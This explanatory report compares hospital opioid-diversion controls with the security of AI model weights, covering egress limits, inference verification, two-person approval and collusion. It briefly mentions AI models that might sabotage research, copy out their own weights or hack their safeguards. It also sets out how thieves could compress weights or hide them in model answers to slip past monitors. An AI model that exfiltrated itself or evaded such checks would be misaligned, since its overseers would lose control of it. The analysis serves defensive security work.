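*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level, SL5, into a more detailed plan. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This first draft, dated March 2026, covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later versions.

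The design puts weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site and hold only the systems that need direct access to weights. The enclaves sit within a larger company network that has no connection to the internet. Training, fine-tuning, answering questions and interpretability research take place inside an enclave. Researchers write their code outside it, and the company tests and signs that code before it can run on the weights.

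Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher can't look at a result, change a line and run the code again on the spot. This removes an easy way to copy weights, but makes it slower to explore what a model is doing.

Every job falls into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to custody of the weights. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the company also interviews candidates for the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND wanted screening every six months for people with access to weights, even at SL3, so the newer draft screens them less often, although it adds intensive monitoring between screenings. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company can't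 investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and they leave open whether SL5 is achievable without government help.

The chips aren't ready either. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in a separate processor to isolate memory and check code, although the AI chip should control both functions itself. Commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attack. They also don't stop someone from combining permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone, which is a harder version of the single-weight problem. One remedy is to allow only larger blocks of code that the company has verified as a whole. Changes to the chips take years, so AI companies have to request them while the manufacturer is still designing the product.

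The draft's acknowledgments include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their contributions don't commit either company to following the draft.

### What Anthropic has promised about insiders

Anthropic has stated publicly that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard didn't cover certain insiders. The standard was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that, in 2025, required stronger protection for models with more dangerous capabilities. The standard initially made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders who were "state-compromised", meaning employees under the influence of a government. On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones.

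The amended policy classified insiders as "sophisticated" based on their access rather than their skill. The term applied to any insider who had standing access to systems that process weights or who could request temporary access. The standard excluded these insiders but covered "basic" insiders, who had no standing access and could not request temporary access. A hospital with the same policy would commit to preventing fentanyl theft by porters, but not by nurses with cabinet logins.

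Anthropic may well have had good controls on those employees, but outsiders couldn't infer that from the standard. ASL-3 also wasn't equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the shared number, because SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees whether or not they work with the weights.

The policy has since changed considerably. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, including outside review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. The 2025 footnote is good evidence of what the company felt able to promise then, but a poor guide to its security now.

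On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as willing to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model's weights take shape, so the delay gives the company time to tighten access before the new weights exist.

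Six weeks may be long enough to withdraw unnecessary permissions and delete stray copies, but it is far too short to put in place the buildings and chips in the SL5 draft. The delay is weak evidence that Anthropic is doing more about insiders, because "security" covers more than theft. CyberScoop describes the safeguards as protection against unauthorised hacking, which could include hacking by the model itself.

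Some other changes at the company increase the number of insiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The earlier essay in the series called for companies to give such evaluators access like an employee's. They don't necessarily need the weights, because a good enough interface would let them test a model as the company's own researchers would.

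### What researchers need and what restrictions cost

A nurse has to handle the drug itself, but most of an AI company's staff only need to use the model. The company could therefore remove their access to the weights and still let them query, test and even fine-tune the model.

RAND takes this furthest in one of its SL5 proposals, a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for releasing them. Similar devices already protect the secret keys that secure websites depend on. The hospital equivalent would be a drug cabinet that injected patients directly, so that nobody handled the ampoule. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models, and it left several problems unsolved, including how to share weights among many chips during training and how to load them onto more devices when demand rises.

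Even a perfect device of this kind would release the model's answers, and someone who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate the original. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its attack vectors. The copy may be worse than the original, but the thief doesn't need access to the weights.

Restrictions also slow research, and nobody in these debates has a good measure of how much. RAND's experts argued most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity or collaboration, and their estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits varied widely. Popular machine-learning software depends on so much outside code that RAND thinks it would probably fail the strict review required at SL4. A company would then have to put a lot of work into securing that software or build its own.

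Training across several sites would also be harder. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network connections between enclaves, so large amounts of data have to move on encrypted disks or other physical media. They concede that this may make some kinds of training impossible. As a speculative alternative, they mention carrying training updates between sites once a day. A company whose rivals link their data centres by cable would be reluctant to accept these limits.

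Staff may also find ways round an awkward system, as the nurses in Sydney did. A researcher who has to wait a day for signed code will be tempted to keep a private copy of the weights if the system allows one. The interface therefore has to be reasonably quick and pleasant to use, or the company must be very good at preventing copies.

Restricting access to the weights also leaves the company's research know-how exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned in July 2026 that this know-how generally can't be isolated as one digital artefact, so some of it can pass to an outsider in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They identify 44 attack vectors and propose five security levels of their own. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what their work requires. At the higher levels, a company might have to restrict remote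 work, travel, communication and ordinary research practices.

A researcher at an AI company who can't access its weights may still know how to train a comparable model, and can take that knowledge to a competitor. But the competitor would have to pay for the training, so guarding the weights is quite valuable even if some know-how leaks. Hospitals don't have a similar problem with leaked knowledge, because they don't need to keep the chemistry of fentanyl secret.

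Restricting access to the weights may also disrupt research less than compartmentalizing ideas would, because researchers who use a model through a narrow interface can still discuss their ideas with everyone in the company. A company that can't adopt every security measure at once therefore has a good reason to start with the weights.

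## Accounting for data that leaves the servers

A blind count can reveal a stolen vial, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. A company could check its stored weights every hour and never detect the theft, because an inventory check only reveals missing files.

The company can still count the copies it has authorised and measure the data that leaves its servers. Measuring outgoing data is more useful, since most thieves have to move a copy elsewhere before they can use it.

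### A register of authorised copies

A register records where each copy is, who approved it and when it is due for deletion, so a company that searches its network for copies can tell which ones nobody approved.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to make such a register hard to falsify. The company records a hash of each saved version of a model in a "model ledger". A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. A server that loads a model computes the hash again and looks for it in the ledger. Other systems record the hashes they encounter and check from time to time that the ledger still lists them, so a thief would have to break into many systems at once to rewrite the ledger unnoticed.

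The ledger shows which version of the weights a server loaded, but not how many copies exist, because identical copies have identical hashes. A thief can also run a copy on their own computer, which will never check the ledger.

A company could instead mark each copy differently. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark that makes tiny changes to some of the weights in one layer of a model, recording when and where the company made that copy. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute, and the team could still read it in full after training the model further. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. If the company found a marked copy, it would know which server the copy came from and could question the people with access to that server, much as a pharmacy questions the people who opened a drawer. But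 the company may never obtain the stolen weights if the thief runs them privately.

### The balance for outgoing data

For data, the counterpart of the dose balance is shorter:

Total outgoing data = explained data + unexplained data

Outgoing data is explained if the company can match it to a separate record, such as a customer's request or an approved transfer. In an invented example, equipment at the edge of a data centre measures 1,000 gigabytes (GB) leaving in a day. Answers to customers account for 940 GB, approved transfers for 50 GB and routine system logs for 9 GB, so 1 GB is unexplained.

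A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. If the whole unexplained gigabyte were stolen weights, and the same amount left every day, stealing a full copy would take 1,000 days, compared with ten days at 100 GB a day.

The difference matters because a company can investigate during those days, and because models lose value as they age. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model that takes months or years to leak may no longer be worth much by the end.

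The sum assumes that the company measures every route by which data can leave. Data carried out on a drive doesn't appear in network traffic, and neither does a copy that left earlier through a backup service. If that backup was encrypted, the thief needs to take only the key, which is small enough to fit within any practical limit on outgoing data.

It also assumes that the explained data is labelled correctly. An engineer who can both send a file and write the record that explains it can make the totals match, like a nurse who charts a dose the patient never received. And it covers only one site, so if ten data centres each had 1 GB of unexplained traffic a day, a thief with access to all of them could take all the weights in 100 days.

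To notice 1 GB of stolen data in 1,000 GB of outgoing traffic, a company has to account for its traffic to within 0.1%, and innocent gaps in its records could easily be larger than that.

Compression shortens the time further. Brown and colleagues reduced a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it further to recover lost performance, using about 0.01 per cent as much text as its makers had used. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The model in the example stores each weight in one byte, or 8 bits, so compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink the copy about sevenfold, from 1,000 GB to 144 GB.

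Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model would still perform this well after such heavy compression. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent when it was compressed less, to 2.26 bits per weight, though it also got much less repair training. The team found signs that larger models compress better, but for the largest one they measured only the error in its weights, not how well it answered questions.

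Brown and colleagues also give a formula for the thief's chance of finishing undetected. If the company has the same probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, that chance is (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days the theft takes. With *p* at 1 per cent, a figure chosen here for illustration, the example gives the following results.

| Unexplained data per day | Size of the copy | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
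|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | under 0.01 per cent |
| 1 GB | 144 GB | 144 | 24 per cent |
| 100 GB | 1,000 GB | 10 | 90 per cent |
| 100 GB | 144 GB | 1.4 | 99 per cent |

Slowing a theft is therefore worth little unless somebody is looking for it. If the daily chance of detection is only 0.1 per cent, as Brown and colleagues assumed, even the 1,000-day theft would succeed 37 per cent of the time. Their formula ignores the likelihood that a faster leak is easier to notice, so it probably overstates the thief's chance of success in the bottom two rows.

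A thief might also settle for part of a model. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, which seems right for a model trained from scratch. The assumption is wrong for a company that takes a public model and trains a small private add-on, because the add-on is the only secret. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, puts such add-ons at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 1 GB a day, a 100-megabyte add-on would take under two and a half hours to steal.

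### Limits on outgoing data

A balance shows a loss after the data has left. An outgoing-data limit caps how much can leave in a given time, regardless of what the data is or who sends it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the secure environments that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers more than 100 new security controls and describes this one as more unusual and experimental than the rest. Because the weights are a very large file, a low cap on outgoing traffic is meant to force a thief to choose between stealing them slowly and causing a burst of traffic that security systems can detect and block.

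Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, but it didn't claim they were that low yet. The announcement gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't work out how many days it would delay a theft. The company reported that setting limits had an immediate benefit, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also considered the limits a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that ever becomes necessary.

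Anthropic staff have since co-written research on tightening such limits. The main obstacle is that a company can't set its limit below the amount of data its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a rough guess that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit alone would delay theft of the weights by about a day.

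That guess is very rough. It starts from another service's trillion tokens a day, at two bytes each, but counts them as 500 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. Corrected, the method gives about 4 terabytes a day for OpenAI. Models may be larger too. One commenter on the post, citing a February 2026 Anthropic risk report that mentions "multi-terabyte model weights", suggests 1 to 10 terabytes both for a model and for the daily text from one data centre. The answer is still about a day, mostly because the two errors have opposite effects.

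An estimate of one day may also be too pessimistic. A thief who used the whole allowance would leave nothing for customers, and as another commenter points out, somebody would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. To avoid notice, a thief could use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. If customers use 1 terabyte a day and the cap is 20 per cent higher, the thief could take 200 GB a day and would need five days to copy a 1-terabyte model.

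The company can lower the cap further by compressing its answers before they leave and expanding them once they are outside, because text compresses much better than weights do. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size, and to 9 per cent with versions of it trained on particular topics. At 9 per cent, a cap that allowed the same number of days of customer traffic would give the company about eleven days for every one it had before.

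They also tried a far more extreme setup, in which a small model outside the protected network drafts an answer and the large model inside sends back only ten yes-or-no replies about the draft. On the harder tests, this fixed between 7 and 38 per cent of the problems that the large model could solve and the small one couldn't. Some of that gain came from the small model checking its own work. The method still fails on most hard questions, so it isn't ready for customers.

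Limits on outgoing data are much weaker when the servers also send pictures and video. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who only reads text receives about 30 kilobytes a day, while one who also watches half an hour of generated video receives more than a gigabyte. They suggest generating images and sound on separate servers, so that the servers holding the language model need to send only text.

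### Checking the answers themselves

Enforcing a limit on outgoing data requires measuring only how much leaves. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, contrasts such measurements with systems that record the content of traffic and rerun the work on other machines. For weights, the second approach addresses a gap in the balance, which counts a customer's answer as explained even though someone who controls the server could hide other data in it.

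Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose catching this by recomputing a sample of answers. This check is the closest thing in weight security to testing a returned syringe, because it examines the contents instead of relying on the label.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer.

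In the proposed system, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than generating the answer.

The match is not quite exact because chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. Occasionally the difference changes which of two tokens the model chooses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that the right token was in real doubt at roughly 2 per cent of positions. The verification server has to tolerate these differences, just as a pharmacy has to tolerate the liquid that stays behind in syringes, and in both cases a small enough theft can go undetected within the allowance.

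The server therefore sorts tokens into three classes. A token is "safe" if rounding could plausibly explain it. Otherwise, it is "suspicious" if it was among the model's most likely choices (the top eight in the main test) and "dangerous" if it wasn't. The company can log the suspicious ones, slow down the accounts that receive them, or hold back an answer and generate it again.

Random checks work here as they do with returned syringes, because a thief who can only send small pieces has to send many. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The check still has to detect the hidden data in that answer.

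The proposal depends on several assumptions about trust:

- The verification server runs the correct code and can't leak the weights itself.
- The log contains every prompt, answer and seed exactly as sent, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- Attackers can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- Attackers can't manipulate the random numbers.
- There is no other way out, such as stealing the hardware or signalling through the timing of replies.

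In the paper's main description, outside attackers can choose the seed for the random numbers, but the appendix assumes that they can't. Against insiders, the log is probably the weakest point, because an engineer who runs both the log and the answering servers could defeat the check. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest using several verification servers run by independent teams, which is the separation of duties that ASHP asks of hospitals.

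The researchers tested four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot users, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity to carry stolen data. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

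These figures are a calculated upper limit on how much data could get past the check undetected. Nobody tried to steal anything in the experiment. Real attackers might get out less than the limit, or might find prompts that leave more room for doubt than the 500 in the test, which the paper acknowledges. The 200-day figure assumes an uncompressed copy, and sevenfold compression would reduce it to about 29 days.

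The paper gives two figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the system wrongly flags as dangerous. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. Neither is low enough for a company to investigate every flag. In 250 honest answers of 500 tokens each, the higher rate would produce 1,250 false alarms and the lower one about a dozen.

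A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), confirmed the problem by applying the three classes to runs of 250 answers and raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule gave false alarms in at least 98 per cent of honest runs. It also missed every run by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker's tokens were only classed as suspicious. The 2025 paper had left each company to decide how to combine flags, so the follow-up shows that one simple way of combining them fails, but it doesn't show that recomputing answers is useless.

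Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the single alarm with a running score. Suppose one in five answers from an honest server contains a mismatch large enough to count. The score starts at 1. Each answer with such a mismatch multiplies it by 1.8, and each answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8), so the score doesn't tend to grow. If tampering raises the share of answers with mismatches to one in two, the score typically passes the alarm threshold of 200 after about 29 answers.

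The real system averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and adjusts the multipliers as it goes. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs. This holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set the rates, so the rates may need to be measured again if the software or the mix of customers changes.

In simulations on four models, the score caught the attacker without the seed in every run, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in honest runs. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. The score detected the faster leaks from two of the models but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. A token can carry at most roughly 16 bits, so a leak that slow fits within the 0.5 per cent that the 2025 paper allowed for.

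Sending a full terabyte at 0.03 bits per token would take about 260 trillion tokens. If the attacker tampered with every answer, a company that sends out a trillion tokens a day would lose the model in nearly nine months, or in about 38 days if the copy had been compressed to 144 GB. Over that time the score would be based on billions of answers instead of 250, but it would rise only if the tampered answers contained more mismatches than the system's baseline for untampered ones.

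## Witnessed drug disposal at a San Francisco hospital and two-person approval for weights

Leftover drug is the easiest part of a dose to steal because everyone expects it to be discarded. A vial missing from a drawer shows up in the next blind count, and a patient who never gets a painkiller may complain, but no patient is due to receive the last half-millilitre in a syringe. Unless the hospital tests returned waste, its main protection is the colleague who watches the disposal.

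### What a witness can check

*Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste* explains that hospitals require a witness to check that the amount the patient received and the amount staff discard add up to the amount dispensed. If a nurse has given 1 mg from a 2 mg vial of hydromorphone, the witness should read the syringe label, check that the syringe still holds 1 mg, watch the liquid go into the waste container and make sure the cabinet entry matches.

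A witness who does all this stops a thief from pocketing the syringe or recording more waste than there was, but won't stop one who has already swapped the drug for salt water, because the two look the same.

A witness can also ask about a full vial before anyone empties it. The editorial describes monitoring software that flags staff who waste full vials, since they could have returned an unused vial to stock, but the software finds that pattern afterwards.

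### Fifty-five disposals in San Francisco

In a study published in March 2026, Cu and colleagues examined how staff witness drug disposal in practice at the San Francisco Veterans Affairs Medical Center. Over six weeks in May and June 2025, observers followed teams bringing patients into the recovery unit and recorded 55 disposals at the unit's cabinet. The staff were anaesthetists, trainees, nurse anaesthetists and recovery nurses.

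In 44 of the 55 disposals (80 per cent), the person disposing of the drug typed in all the details. The witness did so in six, and the two shared the job in five. The observers also noted what the person disposing of the drug showed the witness.

| Shown to the witness | Disposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label and volume | 23 | 41.8 per cent |
| Label only | 6 | 10.9 per cent |
| Volume only | 5 | 9.1 per cent |
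| Neither | 21 | 38.2 per cent |

In 16 disposals, the same person typed everything and showed the witness neither the label nor the volume. The observers counted only what staff explicitly showed, so some of those witnesses may have glanced at the syringe anyway. But any who didn't look had only their colleague's word for what they were confirming. None of the 55 disposals led to a discrepancy, but a false entry wouldn't necessarily cause one.

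Staff waited an average of 32 seconds for a witness, with waits ranging from one second to almost nine minutes. The time at the cabinet averaged 52 seconds. When a colleague called them over, 50.9 per cent of witnesses were giving direct patient care. In nine cases, staff disposed of the drug before they had finished handing over the patient.

The team also sent out 61 questionnaires and got 28 back. The median respondent believed colleagues read the label in 78 per cent of disposals and the volume in 75 per cent. The observers saw staff show the label in 53 per cent and the volume in 51 per cent. Staff seem to have overestimated how carefully their colleagues check, although individual guesses ran from 5 to 100 per cent. Of the respondents, 71.5 per cent thought diversion could still happen under the system. Many also found disposal time-consuming, although the observers recorded short times.

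These findings come from only 55 disposals at one cabinet in one hospital. Allowing for sampling error alone, the unit's true share of "neither" could be anywhere from about 26 to 51 per cent. Staff also knew that someone was watching, so they were probably more careful than usual, and Cu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated improper disposals.

Some of the authors stand to gain financially if hospitals lose confidence in human witnesses, which might bias the results in the opposite direction. Two have a provisional patent application for monitoring drug use and disposal with AI and optical sensors, two own shares in a company that makes camera-based clinical tools, and the paper suggests cameras as an alternative to witnesses. Bias would be unlikely to affect the count of who typed, which would be hard to get wrong, but it could affect the count of who "showed" a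 label, which is partly a matter of judgement.

### When a second person adds security

A second person adds security only if that person sees evidence the first can't control, has time to check it, and can refuse without repercussions. At the San Francisco hospital, staff showed the witness nothing in more than a third of disposals, so a thief who did the same would have looked normal.

Research on a related task, double-checking doses before patients get them, suggests that independent evidence matters a great deal. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90 per cent of the required second checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most of the others, information from the first nurse influenced the second, and these checks didn't significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second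 nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's result only afterwards.

Those nurses were looking for honest mistakes. A thief has a reason to mislead the witness, so a check that misses honest mistakes will probably miss theft more often.

Lack of time weakens the second check further. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's units, calls the second check there "performative at best". The nurses were short of staff and time, and some saw no point in checking familiar drugs for familiar patients. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

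*Pyxis Proximity Improves Narcotic Waste Compliance Among Anesthesia Personnel* reports that anaesthesia staff at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York recalled needing five to 15 minutes to find a witness before the hospital installed a more central cabinet, and about five minutes afterwards. Both times are far longer than the 32 seconds in San Francisco. The hospitals differ, and staff may also remember their longest waits best. The interruption may matter more than the wait, because a witness who has left a patient wants to get back.

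None of these studies measured how often witnesses refuse to sign, or what happens to them if they do. In the Stony Brook survey, all 33 trainees said their witness was another trainee most of the time or always, and 17 of the 25 nurse anaesthetists said the same about other nurse anaesthetists. People who need the same favour from each other every day have good reason to agree to it. Rank can also make witnesses reluctant to object. In a fifth of the San Francisco disposals, a senior doctor was paired with a trainee, who might well hesitate to ask the senior doctor to hold up the syringe.

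### Two-person approval for model weights

RAND recommends a similar rule for weights from SL3 upwards. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and security staff must review any sensitive action, including access to the weights, before it goes ahead. RAND accepts that this may cause significant delay. At SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, even a paper document.

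Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had such a system. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic also requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and uses its model Claude to help with routine reviews. Partners that host its models must have their own approval controls.

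The company hopes that someone who takes over one employee's account will be less likely to reach the weights. Two-person approval should help, because the intruder has to deceive or compromise a second person. Its effectiveness against a dishonest employee whom the approver knows and likes is less certain. Anthropic's report gives no figures for how many requests approvers refuse. Even a refusal rate of zero could mean either that every request was justified or that nobody read them.

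Suppose an engineer asks a colleague to approve four hours of access to the weights to find out why a server keeps crashing. If the colleague sees only the engineer's written justification, they have no independent evidence that it is true. The approval is then like a drug disposal in which the witness sees neither the label nor the volume.

Software can give the approver better evidence by attaching the server's own crash report and a list of the files involved, with their total size and destination. An approver who sees that the engineer wants to copy a whole model to an unfamiliar machine doesn't have to rely on the engineer's account of a crash. As with other logs, this works only if the requester can't edit the evidence.

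AI companies should find it easier than hospitals to make time for a second person's approval, because nobody is in pain while an engineer waits and most research can wait an hour. But when a failure stops a training run or cuts off customers, every minute costs money. Such a failure also gives a thief the best excuse to rush an approval, so a company needs an emergency procedure that doesn't approve every request.

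Being able to refuse is probably the hardest condition to meet. The approver may later need the engineer's approval, and saying no can look like an accusation. RAND's security reviewers can refuse more easily because they don't need engineers' approval in return. At SL4, RAND would also give the security team what it calls "unreasonable" power to resist pressure from developers and company leaders. But a security reviewer may not know whether a researcher needs a particular set of weights, so it makes sense to require one approver who understands the work and one whose job is security.

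The approver also needs to know what the permission allows. Someone who grants four hours of access is like a witness who signs before the disposal and then leaves the room, because the engineer can do many things in that time. It is safer to approve one specific command, which the software then runs exactly as approved. This works for copying a model to a new data centre but less well for exploratory research, where nobody knows the next command in advance.

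### Routine approval

An approver may work for years without seeing a dishonest request. If 20 people each made one request every working day, they would make about 5,000 a year, and a thief might need only one request. Someone who has approved hundreds of honest requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

There seems to be little public evidence on how carefully people check access requests. The closest substitute is research on code review, in which programmers examine each other's proposed changes (pull requests). *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and checked their descriptions for eight recommended elements. A statement of what kind of feedback the programmer wanted was the best predictor of both acceptance and reviewers'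 engagement.

Programmers who explain what feedback they want may also write better code, so this doesn't prove that the wording sways reviewers. But it is a reason to be cautious about any system in which the requester writes the summary, because a thief could use the summary to direct attention to a harmless part of the change.

The order in which a reviewer reads the files may matter too. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Zaidman, 2025) examined comments on 23,241 pull requests in 100 popular projects. In 44.6 per cent of them, reviewers commented on the files out of alphabetical order, for instance starting with the largest change. These reviews covered a significantly larger share of the files and led to slightly fewer approvals. This is probably because reviewers who choose their own order pay more attention, although the changes themselves may also have differed.

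Neither study tested whether reviewers can catch a thief, and the second relied on comments, so it couldn't detect reviewers who approved a change without reading it. A company can measure how often its approvers miss bad requests by mixing fake ones in with the real ones, as many companies already do with phishing emails. With 5,000 requests a year and 20 approvers, one fake per hundred would give each approver two or three a year. The company would learn how many fakes get approved, and approvers would have a reason to keep reading the requests. Refusing would also be easier, since an approver could explain that the request might have been a test.

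### Collusion

Two-person approval can't stop two people who agree to steal together, though a thief rarely needs an accomplice if ordinary witnesses don't watch the disposal. Collusion on a ward is also hard to distinguish from friendship or convenience. At a hospital like Stony Brook, a pharmacist who searched the cabinet's log for pairs who often witness each other's drug disposals would mostly find trainees who work the same shifts.

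Software can make collusion harder by choosing the approver. Suppose 20 people can approve requests, and two of them plan a theft. If the one who makes the request can also choose the approver, they can always choose their accomplice. If the software picks one of the other 19 at random, it will choose the accomplice about 5 per cent of the time.

However, the thief could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request until the software picks the accomplice as approver, with a better than even chance of success within 13 tries. The software therefore has to keep the same approver for a repeated request, or at least raise an alarm about withdrawn ones. Requiring two randomly chosen approvers would stop this pair, because the thief would have to recruit a third person, and anyone the thief approaches might report it.

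RAND's physical security rules for SL4 take collusion into account. Neither one person nor two together should be able to reach the machines that hold the weights without further approval. Selecting approvers at random is less effective against a foreign intelligence service, which might bribe or threaten several of them. It also works poorly in a very small team. If only three people understand a system, they will keep approving each other's requests however the software selects approvers.

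### Ways round the rule

A drug cabinet can require two fingerprints before it opens, but it can't detect whether the witness is watching the syringe or whether the liquid goes into the bin. Model weights are easier to control in this respect, because the software that records an approval can also carry out the action. It can block the copying of a file until the second person approves, cancel the permission if anyone changes the request, and end access at the set time.

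This protection fails if there is another way in. RAND warns that people must not be able to bypass the second approval of security-relevant code by using a "force submit" button, opening the files directly or exploiting a known flaw. Some of its experts also described technical operations or legal staff who hold emergency access to all the encryption keys. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so it evidently still had some.

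The US National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble with this even after one of the largest insider thefts on record. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The agency responded with 40 security measures, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes as a defence against insider threats. The NSA's director wanted all 40 in place by June 2015, including a two-person rule for entering data centres and machine rooms.

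The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the measures in 2016 and found the two-person rule only partly in place. At three of the four sites they visited, auditors saw unlocked server racks, so anyone who got into the room could reach the machines. The agency hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, or the number allowed to move data on removable media. In responding to the audit, it also didn't specify how it would ensure that approvers followed a consistent process for granting such access. Six years after Snowden's disclosures, Defense One (2019) reported that an inspector general was still finding NSA data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls.

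## A machine-learning test on 22 known diverters

A thief leaves a record in the drug cabinet, and so does a witness who signs without looking at the syringe. Hospitals search these records for staff whose habits differ from their colleagues'. Many still rely on monthly reports, while others have bought software that scores every movement of a drug. The best-known evidence for such software is a 2022 study by Knight and colleagues. Its finding about linked records is more reliable than its widely repeated accuracy figures.

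### Monthly comparison with peers

A typical monthly report compares how often each nurse on a ward took out a drug. Suppose nurses on a surgical ward took out oxycodone an average of 40 times each last month, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the counts spread around the average) of 12. A nurse who took it out 76 times would be 36 above the average, or three standard deviations, so a pharmacist would probably look into it.

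If the counts followed a bell curve, only about one honest nurse in 740 would be that far above the average. Real counts don't follow one exactly, and the nurse may have worked extra shifts or looked after the patients with the worst fractures. A nurse who normally withdraws the drug 30 times could also steal another 15 doses and reach only 45, which looks ordinary.

Small wards are also a problem because a large theft raises the average and the standard deviation as well as the thief's own count. With fewer than ten nurses, nobody can be three standard deviations above the average, however much they take, unless the report leaves their own count out of the calculation.

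One improvement is to look at several kinds of suspicious behaviour at once. A 2011 patent application by Miller describes a "diversion score" that gives more weight to the activities that best identify diverters, and then compares each user's transactions with those of peers.

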